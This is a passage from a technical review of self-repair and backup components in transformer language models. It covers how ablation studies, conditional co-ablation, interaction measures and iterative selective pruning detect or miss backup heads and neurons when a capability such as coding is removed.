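| Copy suppression in the intact model, as a share of the right name's lead | about 25% | about 5% |
| Share of the loss that released suppression offsets | about 73% | just over 10% |
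| Share of the remainder that other heads offset (at a loss of about 0.8) | about 80% | about 9% |
| Final change in the lead after a loss of 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.38 |

The smallest model more than made up for the loss, while the largest made up for less than a quarter of it. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar trend in the OPT family of models. Selected backup heads helped at every size, but their combined effect was much smaller in the larger models. A single ablation therefore gives a much more accurate picture of these heads in Pythia-12B than in Pythia-410M.

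These figures are too limited to show that self-repair disappears with scale. Twelve billion parameters is small for a current model, and the figures all concern one sentence pattern. McGrath and colleagues measured restoration of about 70% in a model of seven billion parameters, but they ablated whole layers, asked for facts instead of names, and scored a single logit instead of one logit's lead over another. No one has yet separated the effect of size from the effects of those differences in method.

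Compensation also follows lasting damage to the weights. Gupta and colleagues deliberately damaged ten heads in Pythia-410M by rounding their weights badly, to a very coarse scale. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the right name's lead fell by only 0.54. When they masked half of the eligible heads to imitate pruning, repair was again weaker in larger models. Masking so many heads can remove backups along with primaries, so heavy pruning may destroy some of the compensation that a small ablation would reveal.

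### Dropout as an explanation

It is less clear why a trained model would compensate at all. McGrath and colleagues point out that the Hydra effect protects a model against damage that never occurs in use, which looks like a waste of parameters.

The first explanation was dropout, a training technique that sets a random selection of activations to zero at each step. Because the model can't rely on any one activation, training would favor backups. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, and Wang and colleagues suggested that this was why it had backup name movers.

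The Chinchilla experiments show that dropout is not necessary for compensation. DeepMind trained that model without dropout and without the related technique of randomly skipping whole layers. The Pythia models also had no dropout, and Rushing and Nanda found compensation in them, as did Gupta and colleagues.

Dropout could still make repair stronger. *Copy Suppression* reports weaker copy suppression in Pythia than in GPT-2, but the two families differ in more than dropout. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, while Pythia uses separate matrices. Sharing a matrix gives each token a tendency to predict itself, and suppressing heads might form to counter that tendency. Newer measurements also complicate the comparison, because suppression's share of the lead was larger in Pythia-410M (about 25%) than in GPT-2 XL (about 9%). None of these studies trained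 two models that differed only in dropout, which would settle the question.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) links dropout with less correction between layers. The paper compares the directions of what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed what the previous one had just written. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. The paper suggests that dropout may be the reason, since both designs apply it after the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. If a layer doesn't reliably receive the previous layer's full output, it may benefit less from learning to correct it. But GPT-2 has the best-documented backup heads of any model,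 so backups and this kind of correction probably have different origins.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that unlucky weight updates could act like dropout during training. Such an update might occasionally break a component, and a network that tolerated the damage would learn more steadily. They call this "natural dropout" and say that it is conjecture.

### Iterative inference

Another possible explanation for self-repair is the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer updates a draft prediction in the residual stream, reducing some of its remaining error. If one component is removed, later components can reduce the error it would have corrected, so self-repair doesn't require dedicated backup components.

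Several observations fit this explanation. Researchers can convert the residual stream into a prediction after any layer, and the prediction usually improves gradually with depth. Heads in different layers can often do the same job, and Rushing and Nanda saw the backup name movers copying names in ordinary text as well. They also fed the output of individual heads back into those same heads' input. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium contributed less in proportion to how much of its output they added, as expected if that output marks the head's task as done. But other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of both responses.

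The layer experiments suggest something similar. Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of one layer's output the next layer received, from none of it to double. The more the next layer received, the more strongly it opposed that output, and the relation was nearly linear. When it received none, the similarity between the two layers' outputs became positive, most clearly in early layers, so the next layer was now writing in the direction of the missing output. Released suppression alone would bring the similarity up towards zero, but would not obviously make it positive. The positive value suggests that the next layer could supply some of the missing content itself. Patrawala and colleagues treat this result cautiously because the extreme settings put the model in states that it never reaches in normal use.

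The hypothesis is less good at explaining tasks that depend on a chain of specialised heads. In the Mary-and-John sentences, some heads must detect that "John" occurs twice before others can steer attention away from him, and a later layer can't easily repeat that whole sequence. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that the model does not repair the loss of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, though Gong and colleagues have since found signs of repair there too. The wide variation between tokens and the cases where the model restores more than it lost are also hard to reconcile with a steady reduction in error. Rushing and Nanda think many heads probably don't work iteratively, and they present the hypothesis as speculation that explains only part of self-repair.

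### Repair as a by-product

Compensation may have no purpose of its own. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had in some sense learned to repair themselves, but changed their minds when they saw how much LayerNorm contributed. LayerNorm is there to keep activations within a workable range, and it restores part of a lost logit only because an ablation happens to shrink the residual stream. They warn that other apparent cases of self-repair may turn out to be equally uninteresting. An ablation can produce a combination of activations that no text would produce, and training does not determine how a model should behave in that case.

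The evidence from 2026 favours the view that self-repair is a side effect of something the model does all the time, over the view that it appears only because ablations push the model into unnatural states. Ahmad and colleagues found their straight lines within the range of activations that the core neurons take on real statements, so unnatural inputs to the later components can't be the whole explanation. Patrawala and colleagues observed neighbouring layers correcting each other in ordinary runs without ablation. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21% and grew stronger from then on.

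Suppression may also be useful when nothing has been removed. Head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, and removing its direct effect is enough to shift the model from overconfidence to underconfidence. Gupta and colleagues propose a related explanation for the difference between small and large models. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead peaks partway through the layers and then falls, while in the two largest it is highest at the output. Smaller models may overshoot and rely on later suppression to correct the excess, so an ablation that removes the excess would also remove the need for correction. Suppression and overshoot broadly developed together during training in the four models the researchers followed, but they did not manipulate either one, so the causal link is unproven.

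Another possible explanation, though it has less direct support, is that backup heads compensate as a by-product of a mechanism that is useful even when nothing is ablated. Names appear in many kinds of sentence, and different name-copying heads may contribute most in different kinds. A head that attends less to a name when an earlier head has already copied it would keep the model from counting the same evidence twice. The same mechanism would make the later head compensate when an experimenter ablates the earlier one.

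### Recovery from damaged text

The puzzle about wasted parameters is less pressing if models can tolerate damage without being trained to. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, provide evidence that they can when the damage is to their input. They trained two small transformers, with attention heads but no feed-forward layers, to continue error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then corrupted some of the numbers in new sequences and checked whether the models still continued them correctly. The larger model, with ten layers and about four million parameters, was still right half the time with 40% of the positions corrupted.

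To see where the recovery happened, Garg and Beck ran the model on a corrupted sequence and restored its activations to their uncorrupted values one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring intact positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers almost all the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift when words were misspelt or replaced in science, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. Those models may well have been trained on text with similar errors, so the small models are clearer evidence that recovery can arise from training on clean data.

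Garg and Beck describe this as related to self-repair but distinct from it. Their sequences contained at least 40 numbers that followed a simple rule, so the model still had plenty of intact evidence after the corruption and could use it without replacing any missing component. An ablation removes part of the model but leaves the text unchanged.

They also ablated four, six or all eight heads in one layer of the ten-layer model at a time. Accuracy on corrupted sequences, averaged over the layers, stayed close to its usual level. They conclude that recovery does not depend on the heads of any particular layer. However, the average could hide one layer that matters a great deal, and, as with any single ablation, heads in the remaining nine layers may have made up for the loss.

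## Why importance has to be measured again after a removal

Measuring importance can miss a backup component because it may contribute only when another component is inactive. For example, in a model with three components, component A might add 1 to the score of the right answer, component B might add 0.9 only when A is inactive, and component C might do nothing.

| Removed | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
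| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Component A supplies the entire score, yet removing it lowers the score by only 0.1 because B then supplies the other 0.9. Removing only B or only C doesn't change the score, so removing components one at a time doesn't distinguish B from C. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the score by 0.9, while removing C still has no effect.

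Removing A and B together costs more than the two separate losses added up. The excess is the interaction between them:

$$I_{AB} = L_{AB} - L_A - L_B = 1 - 0.1 - 0 = 0.9$$

where $L$ is the loss from each removal. The interaction between A and C is zero.

Suppose someone wants to destroy this ability by pruning two of the three components. One-shot pruning scores all three on the intact model and ranks A first, with B and C tied. If it then removes A and C, the model keeps 90% of its score. Scoring B and C again after removing A breaks the tie.

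### What measurements on the intact model can miss

Gong and colleagues prove a general version of this point for any score that depends only on three properties of a component in the intact model: its activation, how sensitive the output is to small changes in that activation, and the effect of ablating the component alone. Their first proposition is that a backup component and an irrelevant one can have the same three properties and differ only once the primary components are gone.

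In symbols, let $\delta z_u$ be the change in the logits from ablating component $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ the change from ablating it when the primary set $S$ is already gone. For some model there is a backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$ with

$$\delta z_b = \delta z_n = 0, \qquad \delta z_{b|S} \neq 0, \qquad \delta z_{n|S} = 0$$

and with the same activation and sensitivity before the removal. Any score computed from those facts must give $b$ and $n$ the same value.

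The proof constructs such a model. Its logits include the term $[q + (1-q)\,a_b]\,w$, where $w$ is a fixed vector, $a_b$ is the backup's activation, and $q$ is 1 with the primaries present and 0 without them. The bracket equals 1 while the primaries are present and $a_b$ once they are removed, so the backup affects this term only after the removal. The irrelevant component does not appear in the formula.

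This shows that the problem can arise, but not how often it does. The eight known backups in GPT-2 small are not completely dormant, so measurements on the intact model could show some sign of them. The proposition also covers only facts about one component at a time. A researcher can learn more without removing anything, for instance by reading a head's weights or checking which heads are active together.

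### Interactions with the removed set

A backup can interact with a group of primary components without interacting with any one of them. Suppose either of two heads is enough to keep a backup inactive. Removing one head leaves the backup inactive, so each pair has an interaction of zero. The backup activates only when both heads are removed, so the interaction appears only among all three components.

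For any set of components $T$, Gong and colleagues define the interaction as

$$I_T = \sum_{Q \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|Q|}\,\delta z_Q$$

where $Q$ runs over the subsets of $T$, the bars count components, and $\delta z_Q$ is the change in the logits from ablating everything in $Q$. For two components this has the same form as the calculation for A and B. The second proposition then says

$$\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u = \sum_{G} I_{G \cup \{u\}}$$

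where $G$ runs over every group of one or more components in $S$. In words, the change in a component's effect after a removal is the sum of all its interactions with the removed components, singly and in groups. For the three name movers in GPT-2 small, the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Measuring the component before and after the removal gives the total without anyone having to measure the seven terms.

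The identity holds for any system with removable parts, so it explains what the measurement means but is not evidence about transformers. Its terms can also cancel, so a component whose effect stays the same may still interact with the removed set.

A single number for an interaction can leave out a lot. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Roccotelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three features provide no information about the answer alone or in pairs, but each contributes one half when the other two are already present. One family of pairwise measures gives every pair a score of zero, and another gives plus or minus a quarter. Neither score shows that the features matter only when all three are present.

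### Scoring every component twice

The method that Gong and colleagues build on these results, conditional co-ablation, scores each component by how much its effect grows after the primaries are gone:

$$\text{score}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over the prompts. A change to a likely next token counts for more than the same change to an unlikely one, and adding the same number to every logit has no effect on $\mathcal{E}$. Computing $\mathcal{E}$ does not require knowing the right answer. In the three-component model, where the output is a single number, one can use the square of the loss instead. B then scores $0.9^2 - 0^2 = 0.81$, and C scores 0.

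The subtraction removes importance that a component already had, so a head that matters equally before and after the removal scores zero. But $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of an effect and not its direction, so a head that pushes the model away from the right answer can also score highly if its effect grows after the removal.

The experimenter ablates each candidate once in the intact model and once with the primaries removed. For the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small, that takes 283 runs through the prompts, not counting the run of the intact model. With 48 prompts on one GPU, scoring took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. At the Llama rate, scoring 300,000 neurons one by one would take more than a day, a serious delay for anyone who wants to prune and rescore neurons many times.

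### Finding the known backups

In their main test, Gong and colleagues checked whether the score could pick out the eight documented backups from the 141 candidates. They measured success with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Conditional co-ablation was compared with two faster methods based on gradients. Attribution patching (AtP) uses the output's sensitivity to small changes in a component to estimate the effect of ablating it, so it needs only one forward and one backward pass to cover all components. This estimate can be far too low when a later component offsets the first one's contribution, as in anti-erasure. AtP*, a refinement that Kramár and colleagues published in 2024, includes a correction called GradDrop. It repeats the calculation once per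 layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution, so that at least one repetition isn't affected by the offset. For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, this takes 12 forward and 12 backward passes.

| AUC for the eight backups | Intact model only | Primaries removed only | Change between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the ablation effect | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| AtP | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
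| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

GradDrop helps little on the intact model because it changes only the gradient calculation. The primary components are still active in the forward run, so a backup that activates only in their absence stays dormant. All three methods improve when the experimenter removes the primary components, and improve again when the score from before the removal is subtracted. Measuring again after the removal matters much more here than the choice between ablation and gradients.

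Iterative pruning normally uses the scores in the middle column, which come from scoring the remaining components on the pruned model without subtracting anything. These scores are worse at identifying backups, but they suit someone removing an ability, who needs to remove whatever still supports it, including components that mattered from the start.

With an AUC of 0.941, about eight of the 133 other candidates rank above a given backup on average. Only four of the top eight heads were documented backups, as were about six of the top 20. The gap between conditional co-ablation and simpler scores depends on the kind of ablation. When Gong and colleagues replaced outputs with their averages instead of zeros, the AUC for single ablation on the intact model rose from 0.603 to 0.753, and the AUC for conditional co-ablation rose from 0.941 to 0.974.

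Two rankings that involve no ablation did about as well. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name gave 0.96, but it requires knowing how the task works. Ranking them by how closely their activity follows that of the primary heads gave 0.93 and, like conditional co-ablation, requires the list of primaries. These eight heads could therefore be found without removing the primaries, although the intact-state scores covered by the first proposition did poorly.

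Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by removing the name movers, so their labels favour methods that compare the model before and after a removal. To check for this bias, Gong and colleagues tested the methods on five weak name-copying heads that they had found without removing anything. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on these heads, and single ablation scored 0.444.

All eight backups are in the last three layers, so their depth could also have made them easier to identify. Among the heads in those layers alone, conditional co-ablation still reached 0.909, compared with 0.691 for single ablation.

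The result depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random groups of three, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the true primaries in depth, damage to the task and size of effect on the output. Removing these groups instead of the primaries gave an average AUC of about 0.40 for identifying the backups, slightly worse than chance.

The analyst must therefore already know at least part of the primary set. A partial list can be enough, since listing just one of the three name movers gave an AUC of 0.94. Wrong entries do more harm than missing ones, and adding four unrelated heads to the full list lowered the AUC to 0.74. For a broad ability such as coding, nobody has such a list to start from.

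### Whether the selected heads carry the repair

A high score shows that a head's effect has grown, but that growth may not help the model recover. The freezing test described earlier checks whether it does. In that test, the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation accounted for 0.90 of the right name's lead. But freezing the eight heads that GradDrop ranked highest on the intact model lowered the lead by 1.36, and none of those eight was a documented backup. Freezing the eight heads whose activity most closely followed the primaries lowered the lead by 1.97. Many heads outside the original list contribute to the repair, so a large drop under freezing shows that a group helps the model recover, but not that its members are backups.

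A second test checked whether a circuit was complete. A complete circuit should respond to a further removal as the whole model does, so Gong and colleagues removed the primaries from both and compared how far the right name's lead fell in each. The two falls differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups and by 0.30 for the circuit with the documented backups. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation to the circuit without backups reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

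Heads ranked only by their importance after the removal did even better, at 0.18, although on average only one of the eight was a documented backup. When the researchers froze those heads, the lead fell by just 0.03. So a circuit can reproduce the size of the model's response with heads that seem to contribute little to the repair.

The third test removed the primaries together with eight selected heads and compared the result with removing the primaries and the documented backups. The right name's lead differed between the two removals by an average of 0.99 for the conditional co-ablation heads and 1.24 for random heads, a statistically reliable but modest advantage over chance. For the GradDrop heads, the difference was 2.70, because removing them did far more damage than removing the documented backups.

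### Other circuits and other models

Only the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small has labelled backups, so tests elsewhere need another standard for comparison. Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of primary head from GPT-2 small, one kind at a time: name movers, the heads that steer name movers away from "John", induction heads, and heads that detect a repeated token. They used three prompt patterns for each kind, for a total of 12 cases. In each case, they froze every remaining head separately to measure how much repair it carried, ranked the heads by this measure, and compared the ranking with the one from conditional co-ablation on different prompts.

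The two orders agreed more than chance would predict in 11 of the 12 cases, but only weakly. The mean rank correlation was 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201), where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. That accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ranks. The correlation was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, and 0.03 for heads that detect repeated tokens. Many heads probably contribute almost nothing to the repair, and noise in their order would lower the correlation even for a good score. Even so, a correlation this weak gives little reason to trust the rank of any single head.

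In the last test, eight further models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters had to continue repeated random sequences. Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads, then ten more heads selected by the method being tested, and compared the damage with that from removing ten random heads. Removing the heads selected by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.70 times as large.

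Qwen2.5-7B, with a ratio of 22.46, raised that average considerably. Without that model, the average was 3.55. AtP* with GradDrop, applied only to the intact models, averaged 6.86. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads selected by plain single ablation did more damage than removing those selected by conditional co-ablation. The test also gives higher scores for more damage, but in the Mary-and-John circuit, damage was a poor guide to whether a group contained backups. The test shows that conditional co-ablation finds heads that matter for the task in newer models, but it doesn't show that those heads are backups or that finding them requires a second measurement.

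### Averaging over many removals

One way to avoid choosing a primary set is to measure each component in many states of the model. The Shapley value, from game theory, takes every order in which the components could be put back and averages how much a component adds in each. Gong and colleagues cite Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2020, as a method of this type.

In the three-component model, B adds 0.9 if it comes before A and nothing if it comes after. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.45, while A's is 0.55 and C's is 0. These values distinguish B from C without our having to know that A is the primary component. But they also make A and B look similarly important, and they don't show that B acts only when A is absent.

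An exact calculation for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would require testing more than $10^{43}$ subsets, so researchers have to sample a small share of them and accept some error.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a primary set with a method that needs less computation. They describe the connections into a component as logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. If two heads feed an OR gate, ablating either one alone changes nothing, so a search that removes parts one at a time may keep one head or neither.

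Their remedy combines noising and denoising. Noising, another name for resample ablation, replaces one output in the original run with the output from an altered text. Denoising runs the model on the altered text and restores one output from the original run. Restoring either input to an OR gate brings back the response, so denoising finds both inputs. Denoising misses the inputs to an AND gate because restoring only one has no effect, but noising finds them. The method labels a connection OR if only denoising finds it, AND if only noising does, and ADDER if both do.

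In GPT-2 small, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function. Removing a circuit found by the combined method also damaged performance more than removing one of equal size found by noising alone. The combined method needs only about one more test for each connection. The classification is less reliable, because it depends on how many connections each search keeps, and the researchers assume that both should keep the same number. They also acknowledge that their circuits reproduce the intact model's behaviour no better than existing ones, so the benefit is mainly theoretical.

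Denoising can also miss a dormant backup, one that another component has silenced, because it restores the output that a component had in the original run. In the three-component model, B's output in that run was 0 because A was active, so restoring it changes nothing and B still looks like C. Denoising does work for parallel components that are both active, including the one in Gong and colleagues' proof, whose activation is 1 throughout. The backup heads in GPT-2 small fall between these two cases because they are partly active before any removal.

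| Method | Cost for the heads of GPT-2 small | Separates B from C in the three-component model? |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 141 runs | No |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 12 forward and 12 backward passes | No |
| Noising and denoising | About two runs per head, more if testing connections | No |
| Conditional co-ablation | 283 runs and a list of primaries | Yes |
| Exact Shapley values | More than $10^{43}$ runs | Yes |

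### Redundancy inside one attention head

The same problem can occur within a single head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that divides its attention equally between two positions holding the same information. Attention weights must sum to 1, so blocking one position shifts its weight to the other and leaves the head's output unchanged. The output changes only when both positions are blocked. The paper compares this to a firing squad in which either of two shots would kill the prisoner, so stopping one soldier at a time would wrongly suggest that neither was responsible for the death.

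Gradients have the same blind spot. If $a_j$ is the raw attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ its final weight and $g_j$ the sensitivity of the output $z$ to that weight, then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

When all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally, the differences between their contributions are zero and the gradient nearly vanishes, even if the head depends heavily on those positions together. Edin and colleagues recompute the attention weights during the backward pass as if attention were spread more evenly. This brings positions with different content into the sum, which approximates the effect of blocking several positions at once. Together with corrections for normalisation and for multiplied inputs, this gave the best results at the time on a public benchmark for locating circuits. The attention correction needs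 no list of primary components, but it addresses redundancy between positions, not a separate head that stays inactive until another is removed.

### Hidden interactions in standard scores

Interactions between components affect even ordinary importance scores. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the score from noising equals the score from denoising plus an interaction term, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the three-component model, suppose all three components are inactive on the altered text. Replacing A's output (noising) causes a drop of 0.1 and restoring it (denoising) causes a gain of 1, so the interaction is −0.9. In GPT-2 small, negative interactions lower the noising scores of the backup heads, which helps explain why single ablations miss them.

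The denoising score is close to zero for the heads that detect a repeated name, because they have an effect only when other heads are active too. Ranking heads by either score alone can therefore miss some that the task depends on.

How much the two rankings differ depends on the texts. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task in which the altered sentence differed by one word, but 0.509 for the Mary-and-John sentences with unrelated names substituted. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for the Mary-and-John sentences was 0.15. The interaction is at most the product of how much the altered text changes the component's output, how much it changes everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. The first two factors are small when the texts are similar.

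Researchers sometimes test their methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because the correct circuit is known, but many of these transformers can't reveal the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction between components in 99 of 129 such programs. In GPT-2 small, however, ablating all 144 heads lowered the correct name's lead by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. Adding up scores for single heads could not have predicted this difference.

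Redundancy can also mislead someone who prunes by gradients. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers, each with 20 components, to sort lists of numbers. Some components had large gradients but seemed unimportant because ablating just one of them lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Ablating all such components in a model together lowered accuracy by an average of 43.8 points.

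The paper describes this as 14 times the damage predicted from the individual results, but that figure is the joint loss divided by the average loss from one component. Dividing by the sum of the separate losses would give a smaller ratio. In one of the ten models, the joint loss was 14 points, less than twice the average single loss of 9. A list also counted as correct only if every number was in place, so several small faults could add up to a large loss without any component compensating for another.

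Ye concludes that gradients overstate the importance of these components, which is true if only one of them will be removed. When many are pruned at once, the large gradients were a better warning than the single ablations, which made the whole group look safe to remove.

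## Pruning a capability in repeated rounds

Someone who wants to remove coding from a language model has no list of primary components to start from, and ablating every neuron separately in every round would take too long. Pochinkov and Schoots's selective pruning avoids both problems by scoring neurons on how active they are. One pass over the text scores every neuron, and all their experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card.

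### The algorithm

In the main experiments, Pochinkov and Schoots removed feed-forward neurons as follows:

1. Run the model on a sample of the forget set and a sample of the retain set, and record each neuron's activation at each token.
2. For each neuron, average the size of its activation over each sample.
3. Divide the forget-set average by the retain-set average to get the neuron's score.
4. Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores.
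5. Measure next-token accuracy on both sets.
6. Return to step 1 with the pruned model, and continue until no feed-forward neurons are left.

Each round removes 2% of the original number of neurons, so none remain after 50 rounds. In a model with 200,000 feed-forward neurons, one round deletes 4,000. Pruning everything shows how the damage progresses from start to finish, but someone with a practical aim would stop earlier, for instance when accuracy on the retain set has fallen by a fixed amount.

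The average in step 2 is the mean absolute activation. For a neuron $n$ with activation $z_n(d)$ at token $d$ of a sample $D$, it is

$$I_{\text{abs}}(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|$$

where $|D|$ is the number of tokens. The score is then

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I_{\text{abs}}(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I_{\text{abs}}(D_{\text{retain}},n) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A deleted neuron has zero activation on both sets, so its score is zero and later rounds don't select it again.

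Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 3, 0 and 1 on four tokens of code, and 0, 0, 0.2 and 0 on four tokens of general text. Its averages are 1 and 0.05, so its score is about 20. A second neuron that averages 4 on code and 5 on general text scores only 0.8, so it stays in the model much longer, although it is four times as active on code as the first. A third that averages 0.02 on code and 0.001 on general text also scores about 20 if $\epsilon$ is negligible. The first and third neurons have the same rank, but deleting the first would probably change the output far more.

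Pochinkov and Schoots measured activity as distance from zero because most neurons they examined were at or near zero on most text. They also tried the share of tokens with a positive activation, and the root mean square and standard deviation of the activations. The choice of measure made little difference for feed-forward neurons in Meta's OPT models but a large one in its Galactica models. Mean absolute activation was the most reliable overall.

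Each sample contained 100,000 next-token predictions. In tests with samples of a thousand to a million predictions, larger samples made the pruning more selective but proportionally slower.

### What a new score can detect

Because the sample text is fixed, a neuron's activation depends only on the components that run before it. Deleting a neuron in layer 10 therefore doesn't affect layers 1 to 9 or the other neurons in layer 10, which read the same residual stream. Those neurons get the same scores in the next round if the sample is the same. In the first layer, the surviving neurons keep the same scores through all 50 rounds because no feed-forward neuron comes before them.

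Removing later components can change an earlier component's causal importance, even though it can't change what that component computes on a given text. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, removed whole blocks (an attention layer and its feed-forward layer) from Mistral-7B and measured how much accuracy fell on a set of mathematics problems. Block 17 was moderately important in the intact model and became highly important after they removed later blocks. A score based on block 17's activity would not have shown this change.

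The table lists what can happen to a component after a round has removed the neurons that did most of the work on code.

| Surviving component | Its score in the next round |
|---|---|
| Later neuron that begins to activate on code | Rises, so a later round can remove it |
| Later neuron that begins to activate on code and general text alike | Stays moderate, so it tends to survive |
| Any neuron with the same activations as before whose output now matters more | Does not change |
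| Neuron in an earlier layer | Does not change |
| Later neuron that opposes the right answer and now has less to oppose | Falls, so it tends to survive |
| Attention head | Has no score, because only feed-forward neurons are candidates |

Re-scoring therefore works well for catching later backup neurons that were quiet on code and become active on it after pruning. It misses neurons that, like heads 9.0 and 9.7 in GPT-2 small, produce the same output with or without the primary components. It also tends to spare backups that matter as much for general text as for code. Sparing them may be the right decision for someone who wants to protect performance on the retain set, but it also preserves the ability to code.

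A neuron's score can rise without the neuron becoming a backup. If deleting other neurons shrinks the residual stream, normalisation scales up what is left, and later neurons may become more active without replacing anything. Gong and colleagues measured this side effect for attention heads by holding the normalisation factors at their values from the intact model during an ablation. With these factors fixed, the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. The ratio in the selective pruning score should cancel some of this inflation, because code and general text both pass through the same pruned model, but it would cancel all of it only if both were affected equally.

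Activity is also a poor guide to causal effect in general. Hinostroza and colleagues examined a common activity score for whole blocks, which measures how much a block changes the direction of the residual stream. In OLMo, layer 16 hardly changes it, yet removing that layer lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. They also proved that a layer can have an arbitrarily low score and still be essential, because later layers can amplify a small change. Their score differs from mean absolute activation, but the same argument applies to a neuron that writes a weak signal.

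*Prune&Comp* (2025), a study of removing layers to make models smaller, notes that scoring layers again after each removal accounts for interactions between them, but that the new scores come from a damaged model. It compensates for the damage before scoring again. Someone removing a capability faces the same problem in later rounds, when a neuron may show low activity on code either because it is irrelevant or because earlier pruning has cut off its input.

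### One-shot against iterative pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots compared iterative and one-shot pruning on OPT-1.3B, with code as the forget set. For iterative pruning, they removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons per round. For one-shot pruning, they ranked all neurons on the intact model and removed the top 2%, then the top 4%, and so on. They counted a prediction as correct if the actual next token was among the model's ten most likely.

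The paper's main text reports that iterative pruning performs slightly better than one-shot pruning, but the appendix shows one-shot pruning slightly ahead in the early stages, by a margin close to the statistical error. The appendix also shows that accuracy on code rose over several consecutive steps late in one-shot pruning, although each step removed more neurons than the one before.

The statistical error depends on whether the sample is counted in predictions or in texts. With 100,000 independent predictions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error would be about 0.16 percentage points. But predictions within one text are not independent, and the sample may have contained little more than 100 texts, since each had at most 1,000 tokens. If accuracy varied by 10 points from text to text, 100 texts would give a standard error of 1 point. Testing both procedures on the same texts would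 cancel part of that error.

The early result is weak evidence against the backup argument for iteration. If dormant neurons took over coding as soon as the primary ones were gone, rescoring the neurons should help from the second round on. The first few rounds may leave enough primary neurons in place to keep the backups inactive, or the backups may have been active enough in the intact model for one-shot pruning to find them too.

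If iterative pruning has an advantage late in the process, that wouldn't by itself show that backup components have taken over. After many deletions, neurons in later layers receive very different inputs than they did in the intact model, so scores from the intact model are out of date whether or not a backup has taken over. *Exploring Federated Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this effect in compression, where an already pruned layer passes different data to the next one and so changes which weights are chosen for pruning there.

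### Why code accuracy might rise again

A backup most naturally explains why a removal does less harm than expected, but explaining a rise in accuracy requires a further assumption. One possibility is that a partly pruned group of primary neurons no longer predicts code well but still writes the signal that suppresses a backup. Deleting the rest of the group would then let the backup take over, and accuracy would rise. The work on name movers makes this conceivable, because the part of their output that suppresses the backup heads is mostly separate from the part that promotes the name.

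There are simpler explanations. One-shot pruning removes neurons in order of their original scores, so the late steps delete neurons that were relatively more active on general text than on code. Some of these may have been promoting English words in the middle of programs or suppressing code tokens. Removing those neurons would improve the model's code predictions even if no other neuron took over.

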